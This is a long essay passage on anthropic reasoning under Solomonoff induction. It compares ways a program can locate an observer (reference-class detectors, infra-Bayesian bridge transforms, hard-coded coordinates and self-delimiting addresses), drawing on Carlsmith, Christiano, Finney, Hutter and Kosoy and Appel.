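Carlsmith distinguishes two assumptions that people usually make when they reason about locators. The first is that the shortest programs for your observations simulate a world and extract the observations of somebody in it. The second is that these programs use one stretch of bits for the world and another for the extraction. A program could satisfy the first assumption but not the second.

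Carlsmith finds little explicit argument for either. The usual reason for the first is that observations are long and laws of physics are short. He compares it to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape generated by a very short formula. Giving the formula and the position of a large, intricate region is easier than describing every pixel in it. He finds this plausible for observations too, but worries that we are comparing only the options that come readily to mind, whereas the shortest program is the best of all computable options.

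Carlsmith then tries arguing that the simplest explanation of our experience is that we are observers in an external world, and that Solomonoff induction converges on the simplest explanation, so its best programs must contain such a world. But he is more confident that we live in an external world than that this is the simplest explanation. If "simplest" has its everyday meaning, it isn't clear that Solomonoff induction favors the explanation we find simplest. If it means "has the shortest program", the first premise already assumes the conclusion.

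One could also argue that we are observers in an external world and that Solomonoff induction converges on the truth. Carlsmith finds this somewhat question-begging, since someone who doubts whether the method leads to an external world can hardly grant both premises. The theorems about Solomonoff induction also guarantee only good predictions, which is less than the argument needs, because a program with no recognisable world in it could make the same predictions as one that simulates ours.

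The second assumption has even less support. We can always write the physics first and the extraction after it, but it isn't clear why that would be the shortest arrangement. Carlsmith thinks a program that specified both at once might well be shorter, perhaps by interleaving the two specifications in the same string of bits. He considers the first assumption more likely to hold, but has open questions about both.

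According to Carlsmith, Christiano said in conversation that he does not straightforwardly endorse the two assumptions and never meant his post to be read that way. Readers might infer an endorsement because the pair (*U*, *x*) in his posts has one part for each job. Another person in the conversation, who had been influenced by UDASSA, exclaimed that he had based his whole worldview on misreading a blog post. Christiano's denial fits his 2011 statement that his prior applied to subjective states and not to centred worlds. On that view, the pair is his guess about what the shortest description looks like, and the prior doesn't require it.

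### When the world's bits do both jobs

Carlsmith gives an example of how the two parts could become entangled. A program might use the string of bits that encodes the world a second time, as a coordinate. The location that this string happens to pick out would then be far more probable than locations that need their own coordinates.

In the robot example, suppose a 3-bit instruction makes the machine use the last ten bits of the world program as the coordinates of a cell. The whole program for that cell then takes *w* + 3 bits instead of *w* + 10, so it has 128 times the weight of an ordinary coordinate program. If the cell holds the robot that is about to see green, that robot has a total weight of 129, including 1 from its ordinary program, and the three robots about to see red have a weight of 1 each. Your probability of seeing red falls from 3/4 to 3/132, or about 2%.

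Carlsmith grants that the parts are still separable in a sense, because the instruction to reuse the bits is its own piece of text. But we can no longer work out the locator's length without looking at the world program. If we rewrote that program with different bits, keeping its length and the world it generates the same, the advantage could move to another cell. If the two jobs were fully interleaved, there would be no 3-bit instruction to measure.

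Separate parts make it possible to compare two positions in the same world without knowing how long the world program is. If their locators take *a* and *b* bits, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{2^{-(w+a)}}{2^{-(w+b)}} = 2^{\,b-a}.$$

The *w* cancels, so we can compare two positions without knowing the length of the shortest program for our universe, which nobody knows. Without the second assumption, each complete program still has a length and a weight, but no part of that length belongs to the locator. We would then have to find the shortest complete program for each position, and no algorithm can do that in general.

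A standard theorem about self-delimiting programs partly recovers the split between world and locator. To within a constant number of bits, the shortest program that outputs both a world and a position in it is as long as the shortest program for the world plus the shortest program that computes the position given the world program's text. The length of the second program can serve as the locator's length even if the original program mixes the two jobs. The theorem also covers Carlsmith's example, in which the position takes very few bits to specify given the world program's text.

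The constant limits what the theorem can show. It doesn't depend on the world or the position, but it depends on the universal machine and could easily be dozens of bits, while the robots' coordinates are only 10 bits long. The theorem can show that a randomly formed brain in a vast universe needs a far longer locator than an ordinary person does, but it can't show which of two neighbouring robots has the shorter locator. The theorem also applies only to programs that output a world and a position, and the inductor's programs need only print her record.

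To get a list of the sixteen robots, somebody must be able to take the detector out of the program and run it on the whole world, which is a stricter requirement than the detector having a length. If the detector's instructions also help generate the world, there may be no separate detector to take out.

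## Defining the class by a common detection procedure

If a program contains a separate robot detector, the detector's list is an obvious candidate for your reference class. A proposal on LessWrong took this approach, counting only the agents that one procedure finds. It applies to a program that generates a world, runs a detector *D* on it, and prints the record of item *k* on *D*'s list. Your reference class, relative to that program, is everything on the list. The class doesn't depend on *k*, so all programs that share a world and a detector also share a class.

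### Your share of the list

In the world of 1,024 cells, sixteen programs use the robot detector, one for each robot, and each takes *w* + *d* + 4 bits. Twelve of them print a record that differs from yours, so the inductor discards them. The other four have a total weight of

$$4 \times 2^{-(w+d+4)} = 2^{-(w+d)} \times \frac{4}{16}.$$

If *D* lists *n* things and *m* of them have your record, the total is

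$$2^{-(w+d)} \times \frac{m}{n}.$$

This *m*/*n* is the fraction in the SSA formula, with *D*'s list as the reference class. An inductor who considered only programs that use *D* would therefore compare worlds as an SSA reasoner with that class does. She doesn't need to assume she is a random sample, because a 4-bit index gives each of the sixteen robots the same weight. Another commenter on the same post reached this result without the arithmetic, arguing that if the program searches for a type of observer and picks one off the list, the comparison depends on how common your record is among observers of that type.

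The result is only approximate if *n* is not a power of two. To pick one of seventeen robots, a program needs five bits, which can express 32 numbers. Fifteen of those numbers are unused, and each robot gets 1/32 instead of 1/17. A slightly longer program can correct this by reading another five bits whenever the first five give an unused number. Adding up all the ways to arrive at a particular robot then gives exactly 1/17.

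The same calculation reproduces both answers to the case of the man and the chimpanzee. If the programs for the heads world and the tails world are equally long, the probability of heads is 1/2 with a detector for bearded men and 2/3 with a detector for primates. The primate detector also lists the chimpanzee, which halves *m*/*n* on tails. The man therefore has to ask which detector the program uses, rather than whether he could have been a chimpanzee.

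### Many detectors find you

Your record doesn't tell you which detector that is. A detector for robots finds you, but so does a detector for metal objects, for robots with exactly your record, or for anything that is not a paperclip. Each gives you a different class. Solomonoff induction doesn't choose between them, because every program that prints your record contributes its weight. If *d<sub>D</sub>* is the length of detector *D*, the programs that use detectors give a world a total weight of

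$$2^{-w} \sum_{D} 2^{-d_D}\, \frac{m_D}{n_D}.$$

This is an average of the SSA likelihoods for all the different classes, in which classes with shorter detectors count for more. For the man, if we consider only the two detectors, the average depends on how their lengths compare:

| Detector for bearded men | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter than the one for primates | 50.0% |
| Equally long | 57.1% |
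| 10 bits longer | 66.6% |

So the man no longer has to pick a class, but his answer now depends on which of two descriptions is shorter. Which one is shorter depends on the universal machine, and changing the machine can easily make a difference of ten bits. Someone who thought the choice of class was arbitrary could fairly say that the answer still depends on an arbitrary choice, now the choice of machine.

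The choice of detector mainly affects how likely you are to be in each world, and matters less for predictions within one world. Any detector that lists all four robots with your record and gives them indices of equal length assigns red a probability of 3/4, whatever else it lists.

### What it costs to narrow the class

This average favours the minimal class only if the shorter index saves more bits than the longer detector adds. A detector for robots with exactly your record lists four robots instead of sixteen, so the index takes 2 bits instead of 4, but the detector must now contain a description of your record. If that description takes *r* bits, each program has *w* + *d* + *r* + 2 bits, and the four together have a weight of 2<sup>−(*w*+*d*+*r*)</sup>. The four programs with the plain robot detector have a total weight of 2<sup>−(*w*+*d*+2)</sup>, so the minimal class gets more weight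 only if *r* is less than 2.

For an incompressible 600-bit record, the plain detector outweighs the narrow one by a factor of about 2<sup>598</sup>. The narrow detector is also pointless because it already contains the record that the program is supposed to produce, so a program could print the record directly and leave out the world.

A more sophisticated detector could describe your record by referring to the world, for example as "the same record as robot 7". Picking robot 7 takes 4 bits, and picking you from the four robots with that record takes another 2, which is 2 bits more than picking you from the full list. The detector could also number the different records instead of the robots, with shorter numbers for more common records. Under the best such code, a record that a quarter of the robots share takes 2 bits. Picking the record and then picking you takes 4 bits in total, the same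 as picking you from the full list, but the program also needs instructions for this procedure.

Narrowing the class by a single feature can shorten the programs. In a larger world, 64 of 65,536 robots might have an antenna, including you and everyone with your record. Listing only those 64 shortens the index from 16 bits to 6. If testing for an antenna takes 6 bits, the programs that include the test are 4 bits shorter than those that don't, and have 16 times the weight. In general, a test that a fraction *q* of the list passes shortens the index by log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits, so adding the test makes the program shorter overall if the feature is rare and easy to describe.

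A robot without an antenna gains almost nothing from a test for lacking one. Most of its weight would still come from the detector for all robots, so two robots in the same world can belong mainly to different classes. Bostrom's Observation Equation also allows this, but he left the choice of classes partly to the reasoner, whereas here the lengths of the tests determine the classes.

### Classes as hypotheses again

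The average over detectors resembles Srednicki and Hartle's proposal to assign priors to pairs of a theory and a class and update them on the data. With equal priors, including the narrowest class limited the posterior probability that every cycle of the universe is red to 2/3, even when the alternative theory had only one red cycle in a billion.

With detectors, the two classes have unequal priors. Suppose that both theories have programs of the same length, and that a detector for observers who see red is 10 bits longer than a detector for all observers, so its prior weight is 1/1024 as large. If the wide detector has weight 1, the all-red theory gets 1 from the wide class and 1/1024 from the narrow one. The rival gets one billionth from the wide class and 1/1024 from the narrow one. The all-red theory's posterior probability is therefore about 99.9%.

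The remaining doubt is about one in a thousand, and it would halve with every bit added to the narrow detector. Further observations reduce the doubt because the detector would have to describe them too. Penalizing a class for the evidence it contains therefore has an advantage over assigning equal priors.

Friederich argued against Srednicki and Hartle that there is no true distribution over the observers you might have been. That objection has less force here because a detector is only part of a program that predicts your record, and nobody has to believe that any one detector is true. If someone prefers a particular class and can write a detector for it, the average also includes that class. The guarantee on LessWrong's *UDASSA* page then limits how far she can outperform the universal distribution.

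### Whether finding you settles who else belongs

The commenter who proposed the rule inferred that, since the detector works on you, the whole class must be decidable. A class is decidable if a single algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given candidate belongs to it.

This mattered because the commenters were arguing about how many bits it takes to specify a theory with *n* people in it. If a detector can count the people in any world, we can compute *n* by running the detector on the world program, so specifying *n* takes at most *w* + *d* bits plus a constant, however large *n* is. If no algorithm can count them, that limit no longer applies.

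The inference is correct if *D* returns yes or no for every cell. After 1,024 answers the list is complete, and *n* is 16. But a detector can also find you through an open-ended search. Suppose the robots have unlimited memory, and *D* runs each robot's software and accepts the robot if the software ever makes a prediction. Yours makes one after a thousand steps, so *D* accepts you. The software in cell 900 has run for a trillion steps without making one. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can tell in every such case whether the software will ever make a prediction.

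The program doesn't have to wait for cell 900. It can run every robot's software one step at a time in turn, add each robot to the list when it makes a prediction, and stop at item *k*. It then prints your record correctly, although there may be no way to work out how many members your class has. Such a class is only semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm will eventually confirm every member but may never rule out a non-member. (If the robots had limited memory, a detector could in principle check every state they can reach, and the problem would not arise.)

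The *m*/*n* result also fails for an open-ended search. Since the program can't compute *n*, it can't determine how many bits of the index *k* to read, so the code for *k* must indicate where it ends. A simple code writes *k* in binary and adds one leading 0 for each digit after the first, so 5 becomes 00101. Item 1 takes 1 bit, items 2 and 3 take 3 bits, 4 to 7 take 5, and 8 to 15 take 7.

Suppose the four robots with your record are items 2, 5, 9 and 14. Their shares are 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and 1/128, which add up to 11/64 instead of 4/16. If the one about to see green is item 14, your probability of seeing red is 21/22, or 95%. If it is item 2, the probability is 6/22, or 27%. Your probability of seeing red therefore depends on how quickly each robot made its first prediction, which is not part of SSA.

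A time limit would make the class decidable again. It need not add many bits, since even a limit of 10<sup>100</sup> steps has a short description. But the limit then determines who is in the class, and it excludes slower robots. One could instead end the list as soon as the program reaches you, but then you would always be the last member of your own class, which seems odd.

Computability theory gives some reason to doubt that agents in particular can be detected perfectly. If a perfect detector existed and agents could run it, somebody could build a machine that runs the detector on itself and behaves like an agent only if the detector classifies it as a non-agent, so the detector would be wrong either way. The commenter who first raised the doubt about decidability thought the number of agents would probably still be decidable at least in worlds with private sources of random bits.

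### Rocks, quarks and green balls

The definition doesn't require the items on the list to be observers. If a detector lists solid objects, some indices will point to rocks. The programs with those indices don't print your record, so the inductor discards them, but the rocks still count towards *n*.

Suppose two worlds have programs of equal length and contain the same sixteen robots, but one also contains 240 rocks. The robot detector gives a fraction of 4/16 in both worlds. A detector for solid objects gives 4/16 in the world without rocks and 4/256 in the other, so it favours the world without rocks by 16 to 1. If the detector for solid objects is 6 bits shorter, the average over the two detectors favours the world without rocks by 13 to 1. More rocks would raise this ratio, but never above 65 to 1, because the robot detector does not count them.

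This is hard to accept, because you have seen nothing that bears on how many rocks there are. Hartle and Srednicki rejected the same kind of inference in the case of the Jovians. The weights don't reflect the reason one would like to exclude rocks, which is that nobody could have been a rock. They depend on the lengths of the detectors, and the detector that includes rocks is shorter.

Finney faced a more extreme form of the problem with the table and the number 3. In *Summary of UDASSA*, he doesn't regard being an unconscious object as contradictory, because we all become unconscious when we sleep and we know from experience that consciousness comes in degrees. That may make the question less absurd, but he still restricts the class to objects similar to us. The restriction amounts to a detector for such objects, and he doesn't say how to write one.

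Carlsmith asks why, on UDASSA, he is not a quark, since the language of physics can specify a quark much more easily than an observer. He isn't sure that this is a further objection, and it mostly isn't one for someone who conditions on her whole record. No quark has that record, so conditioning on it rules out the programs whose detector lists only quarks. Quarks affect her conclusions only if a detector lists them along with her, and then they have the same effect as the rocks.

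Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of sampling isn't specific to observers. Burock replaces the people in Leslie's emerald story with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. You have one of the balls and don't know which group it came from. It seems sensible to give the larger group a probability of 5000/5003, which is what SSA gives in the original story. Burock therefore proposes a General Sampling Assumption, under which we reason as if an object were a random sample from all the objects in its reference class when nobody has specified how it was selected. SSA is the special case in which the objects are observers.

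On this view, both stories are difficult because they leave out the selection process. Burock uses an example about wolves to show how much that process matters. If a forest is equally likely to have a pack of five or a pack of ten, and someone is certain to show you a wolf either way, you learn nothing from seeing it about which pack is there. If both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, the probability that it belongs to the larger pack is 2/3.

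Programs with detectors do specify a process. If coin tosses determine the machine's input, they first pick a world, then a detector, and then an item on its list. Because the world is picked first, the size of the list can't make that world more probable, as in the forest with only one pack. The weighting that Burock associates with SSA is *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of members in your situation and *n* is the number of all members. The process is hypothetical, so it describes only the form of the prior and not how you were created.

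Burock concludes that one must accept either that observers are metaphysically special or that there is no reason to favour one physical pattern over another. Someone who defines the class by a detector has accepted the second option. I think that is consistent, but it means that the sampling argument can no longer justify leaving out the rocks, and any reason for doing so has to come from elsewhere.

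### Searching for your own source code

So far *D* has only been a symbol with a length. A detector for observers in general would need a definition of an observer that a machine could apply to a physical world. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses a narrower case, in which an agent knows its own source code and locates itself by finding where the universe runs that code.

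They want to get rid of what they call bridge rules, which are locators that also translate the agent's actions back into physics. They complain that an agent that needs a bridge rule starts out assigning about the same probability to being a random clump of dust in space as to being a robot, since reading observations from either takes about the same number of bits. Such an agent also gives too much weight to odd theories about its own senses. Adding "the laws of physics change when every pixel of my camera turns black" to a hypothesis about camera pixels takes only a few bits, so the agent may take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over the camera would change physics. Stated in terms of particles, the same theory would be very long, because a camera is a complicated object.

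A thousand-bit locator adds only about a thousand bits to a Solomonoff inductor's total loss, but Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can lose far more. For example, an agent that must guess a password of *n* binary digits, and learns only whether each guess is right, may need around 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts.

Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a response to situations in which one can't assume that the true environment is among one's hypotheses. An agent inside the universe is always in that situation, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and doesn't treat any of them as more likely than another. It chooses the action with the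 lowest worst-case expected loss.

The construction starts with a finite set of programs, including the agent's own code run on every possible history of its actions and observations. A *computational universe* assigns an output to each of these programs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, to which one computational universe assigns 63 and another assigns 42. The agent has limited computing power, so it doesn't initially know which computational universe is correct.

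A hypothesis is a joint belief about computational universes and states of the physical world. An example is the belief that a calculator's display shows whatever the multiplication program outputs. The physical states can be cells, particles or anything else that suits the hypothesis, and the hypothesis doesn't have to include the agent's location.

The bridge transform then adds a third element, the set of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. If 7 × 9 has the same value in every member of this set, the physical world runs that computation. If the value is 63 in some members and 42 in others, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer. In that case, nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Formally, replacing the correct computational universe with any other member of the set must not contradict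 the original hypothesis.

In the simplest case, a single program outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with 90% probability if the output is 1 and 20% if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 20% for "on" and 10% for "off", or 30% in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability one can assign to the program not running. This maximum would be 100% if the output made no difference to the lamp, and 0 if the lamp always showed the output.

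The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own code. The agent exists with a certain history if the physical world determines what its code does at every stage of that history. A hypothesis may contain no such histories, one, or many that branch from each other and correspond to different copies of the agent.

The agent must start out uncertain about what its programs will output. If it used ordinary probability distributions, the bridge transform would imply, roughly, that the universe is always running every program. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

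### What this detector can and cannot count

Used as a detector, the bridge transform gives the agent a class of every history on which its own code runs. This class is wider than the minimal one, since it includes a copy of you that has read a different temperature, but it excludes chimpanzees, rocks and other people. The definition is clear for software, but applying it to a human would require deciding which parts of the brain are the program and which are its input. If all your memories belong to the program, the class shrinks to nearly the minimal one.

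A Solomonoff inductor would heavily penalize such a detector, because the detector's program would have to contain the agent's entire source code. Kosoy and Appel make the related argument that a highly intelligent agent with a Solomonoff prior would give this way of reasoning little prior probability and would need a lot of data to learn it. Their own agent already has its code and can look for it without adding it to each hypothesis.

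However, the bridge transform does not supply *m* or *n*, because it records whether the world runs a computation but not how many times. If all sixteen robots run the same code, it can show that the code runs on your record, but not that it does so in four places. A hypothesis has more influence on the agent's choices if it makes the agent's existence more probable, much as in Neal's FNC. Hypotheses with so many copies that every history occurs typically have little influence, because the same histories occur whatever the agent does. I suspect that the theory therefore has the same trouble as FNC in a very large universe, where copies of an astronomer read both 2.7 K and 3.1 K whichever cosmological theory is true.

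The transform can also confirm that a computation is running but can never rule one out. Kosoy and Appel chose this deliberately, because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations. The open-ended search that accepts you but never finishes checking cell 900 has a similar limitation, though its cause is the halting problem rather than ignorance of physics.

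Strangely, this prevents some of the agent's preferences from affecting its decisions. Suppose that it can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, and that it hates the green one. It would prefer a world in which it sees only red to one in which it sees both. But it can never rule out that the world also runs the computation of its seeing green, and it always plans for the worst case, so this preference has no effect on what it does. In practice, the agent must treat seeing neither room as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best. For a selfish agent, death is then always the worst thing that can happen, and an extra copy of itself can never do harm.

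People can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the theory doesn't fit human preferences. About a year after the post, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. The transform starts from the possibilities in which the world runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires, then adds back only those needed for consistency. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but expected it to interfere with learning, because it would remove their original transform's guarantee that a more detailed description of the world can only sharpen the agent's beliefs about which computations are running.

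Agents with different knowledge might also get different lists from the transform. A hypothesis expresses one agent's beliefs, and if it treats some fact about computations as certain, the transform counts that fact as part of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself a physical object, and once it learns the fact, its state depends on that fact. Another agent who knows that the first is rational should then agree. They leave a proper theory of such agreement for later work.

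The mathematics in their post covers only finite sets, and they had not yet proved that their agent learns faster than one with bridge rules. They also listed quantum mechanics as an open problem, since a quantum universe doesn't have an ordinary probability distribution over states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later proposed a solution but described the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

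Kosoy and Appel's agent applies its detector to every hypothesis it considers. A Solomonoff inductor has no such rule, and some of its programs locate a cell directly by its coordinates, without producing a list of candidates that includes you. Running a robot detector on those programs' worlds afterwards would not change the programs' weights or predictions. One of the commenters had already pointed out that ad hoc programs can pick out agents one at a time, without a single procedure that finds them all, so their exchange ended with the concession that a reference class is "a property of some models, not all models".

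## Hard-coded indices: locating oneself without recognising observers

A program whose locator is a hard-coded index has no reference class. Such a program generates the world of 1,024 cells, goes to a fixed cell, say cell 613, and prints the record there. The locator amounts to the instruction "read the data here", and specifying "here" takes ten bits. It contains no description of a robot, an observer or anything else that other cells might match.

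Suppose somebody removes the robot in cell 5. If your program uses a robot detector, it now needs a different number, because you have moved from seventh to sixth on the list. Your coordinate program can stay the same, because cell 613 is in the same place whoever else exists. The program doesn't need to identify anyone else.

The inductor's own search through all 1,024 coordinates never produces a list of the sixteen robots either. She starts with every cell in the world, most of them empty, and narrows them directly to the minimal class, the four cells that hold your record, without singling out the observers who differ from you.

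### Matching observers per cell

The four surviving coordinate programs have a total weight of

$$4 \times 2^{-(w+10)} = 2^{-w} \times \frac{4}{1024}.$$

In general, if *m* of a world's *N* cells hold your record, the coordinate programs give that world a weight of 2<sup>−*w*</sup> × *m*/*N*. A detector program divides *m* by the number of things on its list instead of the number of cells. The weight from the coordinate programs therefore depends on how densely your copies fill space, not on their share of the observers.

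This removes the problem with rocks. Putting 240 rocks in otherwise empty cells doesn't change *N*, so the coordinate programs favour neither the world with rocks nor the world without them.

In the case of the man and the chimpanzee, the probability of heads now depends on how many rooms the machine builds. Suppose that each room is one cell and that the programs for the two worlds are equally long. If heads produces one room and tails produces two, the man's address takes no bits on heads and one bit on tails, so heads gets 2/3. SSA gave the same answer with chimpanzees in the reference class, but here an empty second room would have the same effect as a chimpanzee. If the machine builds two rooms either way and leaves one empty on heads, the probability of heads is 1/2. The man no longer has to decide whether he could have been an ape, but his answer now depends on the amount of empty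 space, which seems no more relevant to a coin toss.

Finney stated a version of the density rule in 2005 and credited it to Dai. Each universe adds to an observer-moment's measure the universe's own measure multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment takes up. Finney predicted from this that the universe should not be much bigger than humans need to exist. He also predicted that if people learn to miniaturise minds, you should be surprised to find that you are a miniature one, unless there are enough of them to make up for their small size.

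The penalty for size is only logarithmic, so the first prediction doesn't rule out a universe as enormous as ours, even though most of it seems empty. If a universe has a thousand times as much space and no more people, each inhabitant's address is about ten bits longer. But a program might need an extra rule about where space ends to keep the universe small, and if that rule takes more than ten bits, the larger universe still has the shorter total description.

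### When a detector is cheaper

Both kinds of program contribute to the inductor's total. The detector programs together weigh 2<sup>−(*w*+*d*)</sup> × *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of robots on the list. Dividing this by the weight of the coordinate programs gives

$$\frac{2^{-(w+d)} \times m/n}{2^{-w} \times m/N} = 2^{-d} \times \frac{N}{n}.$$

The detector programs outweigh the coordinate programs when this ratio is greater than 1, which means when

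$$d < \log_2 \frac{N}{n}.$$

In the toy world, log<sub>2</sub>(1024/16) is 6, so the detector has to be shorter than 6 bits. Neither *w* nor *m* appears in the condition, so it doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how many robots share your record. The changeover is gradual near 6 bits but soon becomes lopsided:

| Length of the detector | Detector programs' share of the combined weight |
|---|---|
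| 3 bits | 8/9, or 89% |
| 6 bits | 1/2 |
| 9 bits | 1/9, or 11% |
| 40 bits | about 1 in 17 billion |

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), Hutter estimates that 111 bits are enough to locate one person in the real universe. He sorts all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation, and by his estimate 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 more pick out one person from seven billion. He adds that plain coordinates in space and time would take more bits, though still very few.

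Specifying the position of a brain-sized piece of the visible universe takes about 277 bits by the earlier estimate. Hutter's lists therefore save 166 bits, but they are shorter overall only if a program can recognise stars, planets and people in fewer bits than that. (Both locators also need a time, which adds a similar amount to each.) In ordinary text, 166 bits is about 21 characters, and it is hard to believe that anyone could define a person, or even a star, in so few. Coordinates are therefore almost certainly the shorter locator in a universe no larger than the visible one.

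The result could change if observers are much rarer. *N*/*n* is the average amount of space per observer, and each tenfold increase in it raises the limit on the detector's length by 3.3 bits. If a universe contains one person for every 10<sup>3000</sup> brain-sized pieces of space, the limit is about 9,966 bits, and a 9,000-bit detector for people would outweigh the coordinates by a factor of 2<sup>966</sup>. Enlarging the universe doesn't raise the limit if the number of people grows in proportion, since *N*/*n* stays the same. So whether the best programs for your observations contain a reference class may depend on how rare observers are, which nobody knows.

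### Reading a brain without recognising it

Ten bits are enough in the toy world because the *w* bits already include the instruction to print a robot's record. A program that locates a person would also have to decode the particles in the person's brain and follow the brain as the Earth moves and the person walks about. Hutter's observer process specifies the observer's orientation and perceptual abilities as well as its location, and he uses a video camera as the observer to avoid modelling a human.

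Carlsmith finds this puzzling. He would expect a locator that just reads bits from some place in the universe to return meaningless ones from a random spot. To return one person's stream of experience, it seems to need sophisticated concepts like "observation" and "observer", which take many bits to write down. He would have expected simpler locators to dominate, perhaps ones that read off the history of a quark.

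An inductor's record does rule out the quarks. Carlsmith replies that this shows which locators matter if the theory is true, but that the theory still made a bad prediction beforehand. He grants that he may be asking too much, since neither SIA nor SSA explains why we are observers at all.

But converting something into a record is different from recognising it, so his puzzle does not turn the index into a detector. A procedure that reads brains would print gibberish if the program pointed it at a rock, without indicating that the rock was not an observer. A detector program also needs such a procedure, so the procedure's length mostly cancels out of the comparison. It cancels less completely if the detector and the procedure can share code, in which case the detector adds less length than it appears to.

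### Addresses in an infinite universe

If a universe contains infinitely many copies of you, you can't consider yourself equally likely to be any of them. Probabilities must add up to one, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. Some physicists therefore count only the observers in a large but finite region, whose boundaries they have to choose.

Addresses remove the need for a boundary. Suppose the cells form an endless row, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No fixed number of digits is enough to number them all, so each address has to mark its own end. With the simple code from the open-ended search, the address of cell 1 has a weight of 1/2, the addresses of cells 2 and 3 have a combined weight of 1/4, those of cells 4 to 7 have 1/8, and all the weights add up to 1. The whole infinite universe therefore has a total weight of 2<sup>−*w*</sup>, and the first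 million or so cells have all but about a millionth of it. A code with shorter addresses for distant cells would give those cells more weight, but no self-delimiting code can bring the sum above 1.

Christiano's example is an observer who lives a certain number of steps after the start of time. The number has 56 decimal digits, or 185 binary digits, and takes 369 bits to write in the simple code. Such an observer has a very small but nonzero weight.

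Addresses also deal with freak observers, if ordinary ones have short enough addresses. Say that every cell of an infinite universe has a chance of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup> of holding, by accident, a copy of you with your whole record. There will then be infinitely many such copies. But the weights of all the addresses add up to at most 1, so we should expect the copies together to get at most 2<sup>−1000</sup>. If the copy with an ordinary history lives early in the universe and has a 300-bit address, it gets 2<sup>−300</sup>, which is 2<sup>700</sup> times as much. (The real chance of a freak copy would be far smaller.)

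Carlsmith compares the situation to a library that holds every possible book of a certain length, with a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal outside. The library also contains *Hamlet*, but "print the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter instruction than any for finding the copy on the shelves.

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, use such randomly formed brains to argue that a physical theory does not always tell agents what they should expect to observe. Srednicki and Hartle had filled that gap by choosing a distribution that favours observers near the Big Bang. Here, address lengths produce a similar preference without anyone choosing it, as long as the addresses count time from the beginning.

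Space is harder to index than time, because an infinite space may have no centre or edge to count from. The program then has to start from an arbitrary cell, and people near that cell get the shortest addresses even if nothing physical distinguishes them from anyone else.

### Soul magnetism

Among the people who make your observations, you are therefore more likely to be one whose locator is short. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if such people attracted souls more strongly.

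Carlsmith's example is a million identical men called Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. The locator contains the room number in binary. His machine reads three symbols instead of two, so every extra digit divides the weight by three. The number 10 has four binary digits and the number 1 has one, so you are 27 times more likely to be Joe 1 than Joe 10. The number 1,000,000 has twenty binary digits, so you are over a billion times more likely to be Joe 1 than Joe 1,000,000.

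Carlsmith objects that nothing about the Joes justifies this, since they are equally real and their brains are the same. In his example, you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you can't tell which waking this is. The number 2 takes one digit more than the number 1, so on this view you should be 75% confident of being in room 1. Someone offers you a bet that pays you 30 dollars if you are in room 1 and costs you 70 if you are in room 2. Your expected gain is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = 5 dollars, so you accept in both wakings and always lose 40 dollars overall. Carlsmith also doesn't expect that he would find himself in room 1 three times out of four.

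The effect is as large as it is in these examples because the addresses mark their own end. If another part of the program fixes the number of rooms, every room number can have the same length, as with the coordinates in the toy world, and those programs give all the Joes equal weight.

Some rooms would still have a short address, since a program can produce twenty zeros without listing them. But in a building with 2<sup>20</sup> rooms, addresses shorter than 10 bits can cover at most 1,023 rooms, fewer than one in a thousand. So most of the Joes would not differ much, although a few would have a large advantage.

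Landmarks also favour some observers over others. Suppose a world has 2<sup>40</sup> cells and one monument, which a 12-bit program can find. A robot in one of the 1,024 cells nearest the monument then needs a locator of 22 bits, while a robot elsewhere needs 40, so the nearby robot gets 2<sup>18</sup> (about 260,000) times as much weight. Whether this happens in our universe depends on how hard the landmarks are to describe. Defining a supermassive black hole in terms of particles might take more bits than the landmark saves, even though an astronomer can easily spot one.

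Defenders of UDASSA can also say that any theory must favour some observers in an infinite universe, because equal shares of probability are impossible there. Carlsmith accepts that this is the best reason to tolerate soul magnetism. He doubts that it can be kept mild in finite cases, though, because each extra symbol in a locator reduces an observer's weight so much and the shortest locators account for most of the total weight.

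His deeper complaint is that nobody knows what the shortest locators are. He imagines a row of ten identical people whose rooms are numbered with primes from left to right and whose hats get larger from right to left, with pigeons on every second hat. SIA and SSA both assign a 10% chance of being each person. A follower of UDASSA would first have to know whether primes, hats or pigeons have the shortest description on the universal machine.

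Carlsmith considers responding by treating the ten people equally until somebody finds out. This seems sensible for ten people, but it gives no guidance in an infinite row, where addresses were supposed to help most.

### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano applied his theory to a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you. Slicing it down the middle would make two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. Either the thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones together, or slicing it creates something of moral value.

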